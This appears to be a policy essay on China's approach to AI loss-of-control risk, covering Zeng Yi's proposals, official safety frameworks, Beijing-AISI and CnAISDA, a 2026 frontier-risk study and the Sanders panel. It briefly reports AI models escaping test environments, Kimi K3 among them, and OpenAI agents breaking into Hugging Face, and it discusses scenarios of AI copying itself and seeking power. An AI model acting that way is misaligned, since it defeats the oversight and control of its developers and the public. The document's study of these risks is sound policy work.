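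Sun Xiaoxia, a law professor at Zhejiang University, makes a more philosophical case against letting fear guide the law in *中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("AI legislation in China"), published in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century. He separates what a system can do (能) from how well it understands, reasons and judges (智). For him, the most dangerous AI has great power to act but poor judgement. The danger also depends on the task, since the same unexplainable model may be fairly harmless in a game but unacceptable in a hospital. Sun therefore wants the law to match a system's capability and judgement to the job it is given.

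He thinks "risk anxiety" (風險焦慮) gets in the way of this. People treat bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence as though they must all arrive at once, when several risks are less likely to occur together than any one of them is alone. A legislator who forgets this will regulate weak systems as if they were strong and hold back useful technology.

Sun is right about the probabilities, but they don't count against a rule on loss of control. Such a rule has to guard against only one of these risks, and that risk is no less likely because privacy leaks may not happen at the same time. His own analysis gives some support to frontier rules. He criticises the EU's AI Act for classifying AI mainly by its use, because this may overregulate immature systems and underregulate highly autonomous ones, whose risks span many fields. He wants the law to classify systems by their technical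 and cognitive maturity as well, and a rule for frontier models would do something very similar. His worry about powerful systems with poor judgement is also close to Zeng's worry about AI that does not understand what it is doing.

Zhang and Yao object to the method of legislation more than to its subject. Zhang favours "small, fast and targeted" rules for concrete risks "rather than hypothetical future scenarios". Yao told Southern People Weekly that a comprehensive law is "by no means the best path". He points to the EU, which legislated early and now finds its law hard to put into practice and harder to adjust. A detailed law on frontier AI could have the same problems if, for example, it set a threshold based on computing power and developers then found a way to build equally dangerous systems with less.

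This is a serious objection to writing technical details into a statute, but small steps work only when people survive their mistakes and can correct them. Loss of control is also no longer purely hypothetical, so the subject now meets Zhang's own test. She describes the separate rules as steps towards a general law, and she had already helped to write a draft with an article on general AI.

China could therefore act without passing a giant law. A short rule could require laboratories to report any escape from a test environment and to have outsiders check the barriers before the laboratories test how well agents can hack. Regulators could issue it quickly and revise it often, as Yao recommends. The rule would cover the stage of development that China's service rules mostly miss, though it would not make superintelligence safe.

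### From a runaway horse to a self-accelerating trend

Chinese officials were talking about human control well before they had rules for it. At the Security Council meeting that Zeng briefed in July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun said that AI must not run away "like a wild horse". He called on countries to prevent risks beyond human control, and on leading companies to avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences. He also wanted people to be able to press a button at critical moments, which the UN's interpreters called a "pause button" and the Chinese mission's English text, quoted by MIRI, calls a "stop button". It is therefore unclear from the English versions whether he wanted people to be able to pause a system or shut it down for good.

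The first detailed official loss-of-control scenario came in September 2024, in an AI safety framework released under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

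The September 2025 version added that such a system might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that loss of control here meant risks to human survival and development. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. According to the column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), it warns that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend" and that people should watch whether this could exceed human control.

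The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are more practical. Developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, which makes it sound like an engineering fault, whereas the frameworks describe AI that competes with humans for power. Both count as loss of control, but a company that guards well against engineering faults could still be quite unprepared for AI that seeks power.

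President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to the passages MIRI quotes. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Officials who want stricter rules can now cite his speech.

Companies have far fewer legal duties than this list of texts suggests. The speeches impose none, and the frameworks are policy guidance, useful to the people who write standards and rules, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from them. The legal status of the agent guidelines is less clear. The Straits Times writes that they "require" developers to act but mentions no penalties, so they are probably strong official guidance and not enforceable law. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside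 safety assessments but do not require it. Only the general laws on data and cybersecurity and the ministries' measures on particular services clearly bind companies, and none of these was written mainly to stop an AI from escaping control.

### Suspicion of foreign warnings

Thorbecke reports that Beijing has dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back. This does not necessarily contradict the frameworks or Xi's speech, since a government can believe in a danger and still distrust those who warn about it, particularly foreign competitors. Thorbecke does not say which officials used the word "fearmongering", so her column is better evidence of a general mood than of a settled policy on loss of control.

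On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. He also called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports. A security minister may well see stronger Chinese AI as the answer to dangerous foreign AI. Eric Xu of Huawei came close to saying this when he suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can "feel the risks" that worry the Americans. But a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had already got around the barriers of a test environment, so Chinese developers may not have to wait to feel those risks.

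Chinese leaders now accept that AI could escape control, and they want monitoring, emergency plans and international rules. Zeng wants these too, but unlike them, he has also signed a call for a pause.

### Similar words and their sources

Some official language closely resembles Zeng's, but it is unclear whether he influenced it. The timing is some evidence that he did, since he spoke before Zhang Jun at the Security Council and Zhang thanked him by name. But ambassadors usually arrive with a prepared text, and Secretary-General António Guterres, who spoke before both of them, had already warned of "existential risks" and said that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. When Xi agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, he was accepting something that many governments and scientists, including Zeng, wanted.

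The case that Zeng influenced the 2024 framework is stronger. Senior Chinese officials had heard the Beijing red lines six months earlier, and the framework includes two of the same dangers, AI that copies itself and AI that seeks power. The red lines may have influenced it, but Zeng would then share the credit with the other signatories. The drafters could also have taken this scenario from the international literature on AI safety, where it had been common for years.

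Better evidence of Zeng's influence would be a drafting record, an official who credited him, or a phrase he coined that later appeared in a government text. His most distinctive ideas, the symbiotic society and the claim that AI is dangerous because it understands nothing, do not appear in the accounts of the frameworks by Reuters and Thorbecke. Xue's remark about the governance principles is firmer evidence, because it places Zeng on the committee that wrote them. But those principles were general guidance and predated the frameworks that describe AI competing with humans for control.

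## The safety institutions he has proposed and helped to build

Zeng has mostly asked for new institutions at the international level. He proposed three between June 2023 and early 2026, and was vague about what powers each would have.

| Proposal | What it would do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| A Global AI Safety Committee of all countries (June 2023) | Help countries guard against AI dangers together; no stated powers | Nobody set it up; the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance comes closest |
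| A Security Council working group on AI (July 2023) | Advise Council members on near-term and long-term dangers | The Council does not appear to have created it |
| An "efficient and effective international institution" (early 2026) | Coordinate AI governance and ensure safety, building on the UN's scientific panel and dialogue | The panel and dialogue have started work, but neither has such a role |

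The June 2023 essay for the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance mentions the committee in one sentence. Zeng said a little more about the working group to the UN Security Council. He thought experts could work together more flexibly than diplomats and reach a scientific consensus more easily, and could then help Council members make decisions. The group would have had no power to make decisions itself.

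The UN's work on AI went ahead mainly outside the Security Council. At the same meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres announced the expert advisory body that Zeng later joined. In 2024 that body recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. Zeng's third proposal therefore builds on a panel and a dialogue that he had helped to recommend. In the China Daily excerpts he asks only that this work be "further deepened and continued".

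The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and governments held the first dialogue in Geneva the following week. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments talk, but neither can inspect a laboratory or stop a training run. Later that month in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement for the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental organisation with safety among its purposes. It is still far from being a committee of all countries.

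Zeng did not explain how any of his three bodies would check what countries and companies were doing, or what would happen to those that broke the rules. Other speakers at the 2023 meeting said more about these problems. Guterres welcomed calls for a UN agency that would administer agreed systems of monitoring, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model. He also pointed out that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world and leave very little trace. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, warned that regulation would fail if it began with "grand policy ideas" and had no good measurements behind them, an objection that could also be made to Zeng's proposals.

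Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a study from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation best known for its annual meeting in Wuzhen. They and their co-authors proposed a UN platform with a mandate from the General Assembly, which would set standards, review whether countries kept their commitments and have some authority over implementation. Treaties would gradually make compliance compulsory. In an emergency, countries would follow joint procedures for suspending risky experiments, halting the deployment of a model or freezing financial flows.

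Such a platform could help address loss of control, but the plan leaves open who would order a halt and what would happen if a country refused. It relies heavily on reputational damage to penalize countries that break the rules. The General Assembly cannot normally bind its members, and a treaty binds only the countries that join it, so the United States or China could decline to join and continue as before.

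### Beijing-AISI and CnAISDA

Zeng has had more practical success inside China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, compares Beijing-AISI to an AI safety institute for the city of Beijing. AI safety institutes are state-backed bodies that study or test the risks of advanced AI. After Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, several Chinese groups seemed to compete to become China's national one, and Beijing-AISI may have been among them.

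Zeng became the head of Beijing-AISI some time after June 2024. Its role suggests that the city government supports it, but its exact founding date, funders and budget are unclear. It appears to test Chinese models for safety, and is best known for ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests. Its staff also helped to write the World Internet Conference studies. A bad score on Beijing-AISI's tests may embarrass a developer but does not oblige it to change or withhold a model.

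The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. It made its debut in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI Action Summit. Singer and his co-authors found that it mainly represents China in international discussions and also advises the government. It does not test models, although some of its members do.

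At the time of the study, CnAISDA did not seem to have its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute, by contrast, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but its exact relationship to the state was unclear. A network let the government avoid choosing among the competing groups.

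CnAISDA's founding document calls for scientific agreement on red lines, and for early warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". However, CnAISDA had limited resources and no means of enforcing such thresholds.

Zeng helped to build CnAISDA, but there is no evidence that he runs it. Singer and colleagues name him as one of four notable figures behind it, with Fu, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In a speech at the UN that September, he showed a slide with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA had when it appeared five months later. He must have been involved in the planning or known a good deal about it.

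The study connects Zeng to CnAISDA through his professorship at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and treats Beijing-AISI as a separate, municipal body. Zeng is the clearest link between the two. He directs Beijing-AISI, which tests models, while CnAISDA, which represents China abroad, is centred at Tsinghua.

### The 2026 study of frontier AI

A year after the first study, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a second, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It divides the risks into five classes.

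| Risk class | Example | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Fraudsters used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials | Substantial harm, with incidents rising rapidly |
| False information | A deepfake video claimed that an Irish presidential candidate had withdrawn | Substantial harm, with a growing reach |
| Critical systems | Many banks could suffer at once if a shared AI supplier failed | Increasing harm, with potentially significant effects |
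| Social and structural effects | Pupils who practised maths with an answer-giving AI, then lost it, scored about 17% lower in exams than pupils who had not used AI | Limited harm so far, but accumulating |
| Catastrophic and existential risks | Models crossed the boundaries of test environments and affected real systems | Some harm emerging, with severe potential consequences |

The writing group considers misuse, false information and critical systems the most pressing concerns. It thinks the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood, and it wants testing and safeguards in place before anyone deploys a dangerous system.

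The group also used 22 indicators to assess how well 24 countries had prepared. For each indicator, researchers searched public documents for answers to several yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country had an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They put each country in one of five tiers on each indicator, and counted the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". They did not give countries an overall score or rank.

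Of the 24 countries, 16 had such arrangements for setting standards and 16 for monitoring signs of risk. Only seven had them for sharing information and holding exercises across borders, six for reporting incidents and near misses, and five for controlling deployment.

The researchers recorded a "no" when they found no public evidence, so a secretive government could look less prepared than it was. To do well on deployment control, a country needed a recent case of a regulator suspending, withdrawing or restricting an AI product. Action by a privacy regulator against a chatbot could count, so even a good result is weak evidence that a country could stop an AI that had escaped control.

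Extinction is much more prominent in Zeng's speeches than in the study. In 2023 he too called the short-term danger more pressing, but he meant that existing AI might threaten human survival, while the short-term dangers in the study are mostly fraud, deepfakes and system failures. The study also leaves out military AI, including the danger that AI might worsen distrust between countries or make decisions about nuclear weapons. That danger was the most concrete route to mass death in his Security Council briefing.

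This does not show that he has changed his mind. Dozens of people contributed to the study, including employees of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, and a disclaimer says the study does not represent any individual's position. One passage is very close to what he told Senator Sanders's panel in April. It says humanity lacks "rigorous scientific guarantees" that superintelligence would remain controllable, and urges caution over research that could lead to it until it is adequately safe. This call for caution is milder than the prohibition in the October 2025 statement. Unlike Zeng, the group leaves consciousness out of its definition of superintelligence.

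The remedies are more modest and more practical than those of 2025. Countries would agree on test methods, name emergency contacts, hold joint exercises and share reports of near misses. Verification would include reviewing companies' records and testing how their systems behave. The group also suggests exploring technical checks, such as hardware that can confirm what it is running. Countries could start on most of this without waiting for a treaty.

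### The Sanders panel and its critics

Senator Sanders held his panel at the Capitol on the evening of Wednesday 29 April 2026, the date given in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026). Zeng and Xue joined by video from China, where it was already seven on Thursday morning, which is probably why Pekingnology dates the panel 30 April. The other guests were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal.

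Sanders asked whether countries could cooperate on AI, as they had tried to on nuclear weapons and pandemics. Xue replied that their efforts so far were fragmented and "not very effective". He blamed uncertainty about the risks, technology that moves faster than governance, and rivalry between the major AI countries.

The reaction illustrated the last of these. In a preview of the event, Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, described the Chinese guests as closely linked to the Communist Party. Butler, in *Bernie the Dupe*, a newsletter from the Wall Street Journal's opinion section, called Sanders "China's useful AI idiot". A Washington Post editorial dismissed his hopes of working with China on AI as a dangerous "fantasy". Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, thought Sanders's concerns were overstated but deserved respect. He objected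 to discussing them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party.

The serious argument behind these attacks is that scientists with posts in Chinese state institutions may not be free to contradict their government, and even sincere ones cannot commit it to anything. If the United States slowed down, China might promise to do the same and then carry on in secret. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good*, published before the panel, predicted that China would not reciprocate. It added that powerful countries tend to set international rules, so a country that gave up its lead would also lose influence over how others use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew the same conclusion, saying "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

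Neither Zeng nor Xue mentioned Bessent or the Post at the panel, so their remarks answer this argument only indirectly. Xue rejected the argument's premise. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) quotes him calling the idea of a US–China race an "inaccurate narrative". He saw a global contest to build the best safe and reliable model. He acknowledged the two countries' rivalry but wanted "safe zones" where they could still work together, because danger in one country would endanger everyone. Zeng said that scientists must stay independent and speak from science, not from interest, which is a good principle but will not reassure anyone who doubts that a Chinese scientist can follow it.

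Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, gave a more practical reply in June, based on shared interests rather than goodwill. He wanted the two governments to set up a joint committee that would develop tests for power-seeking and other dangerous behaviour in AI. They could also track AI agents built by criminals or extremists, who threaten both countries, and let their universities work together more openly.

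After the panel, a writer for Responsible Statecraft called Bernie Sanders the only prominent politician asking for serious international cooperation on the risk. In his Senate office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* of 11 May, he welcomed plans for President Trump and Xi Jinping to discuss the risk. Wong reports that after the summit Trump said the two leaders had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

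The critics are right that Zeng has no good answer on verification. But countries can cooperate without trusting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles because each side could count the other's. Nobody can yet count AI training runs so reliably, which is a strong objection to a mutual pause. This problem matters much less for an exchange of accident reports, where a partner who cheats gains little. Joint testing is harder to judge because, as Singer and colleagues note, American policymakers worry about inadvertently improving capabilities with both military and civilian uses.

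Bessent's alternative, an American standard, would make Chinese AI safer only if Chinese developers followed it, and they would have little reason to if its purpose was to keep them behind. Leading the field does not make a country safe either, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, an American company.

### Does his position discredit him?

Zeng's state ties matter most when he talks about China. He sits on a state committee, leads a municipal institute and has recommended Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative to the world. The 2025 World Internet Conference study puts the UN at the centre of AI governance, as China's diplomats do, and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking. Outsiders cannot easily separate his opinions from his government's, so his account of Chinese regulation or intentions needs corroboration from other evidence.

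The same suspicion applies to other countries. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an article from Tsinghua University, argues that defining AI risk has become a form of international competition. In Dong's account, China challenges Western dominance by calling AI safety a "global public good", while American talk of existential risk makes Silicon Valley's companies look like essential partners in controlling the danger. A national interest is not enough to discredit a warning, since almost everyone who could give one has such an interest.

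Zeng's warnings about AI itself do not depend on his credibility, since Tegmark and Krueger, who hold no Chinese posts, are at least as alarmed. The warnings are also not especially convenient for Chinese companies. The pause letter he signed applied to every laboratory, and his institute published very poor scores for ByteDance's Doubao on power-seeking and human agency.

The same ties give him an audience in Beijing that foreign scientists lack. Singer and his co-authors say policy ideas often reach Chinese leaders mainly through academics, and they think the group behind CnAISDA may already be influencing those leaders. They also suspect that the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. If so, it could welcome Zeng's speaking abroad while ignoring his advice on domestic policy.
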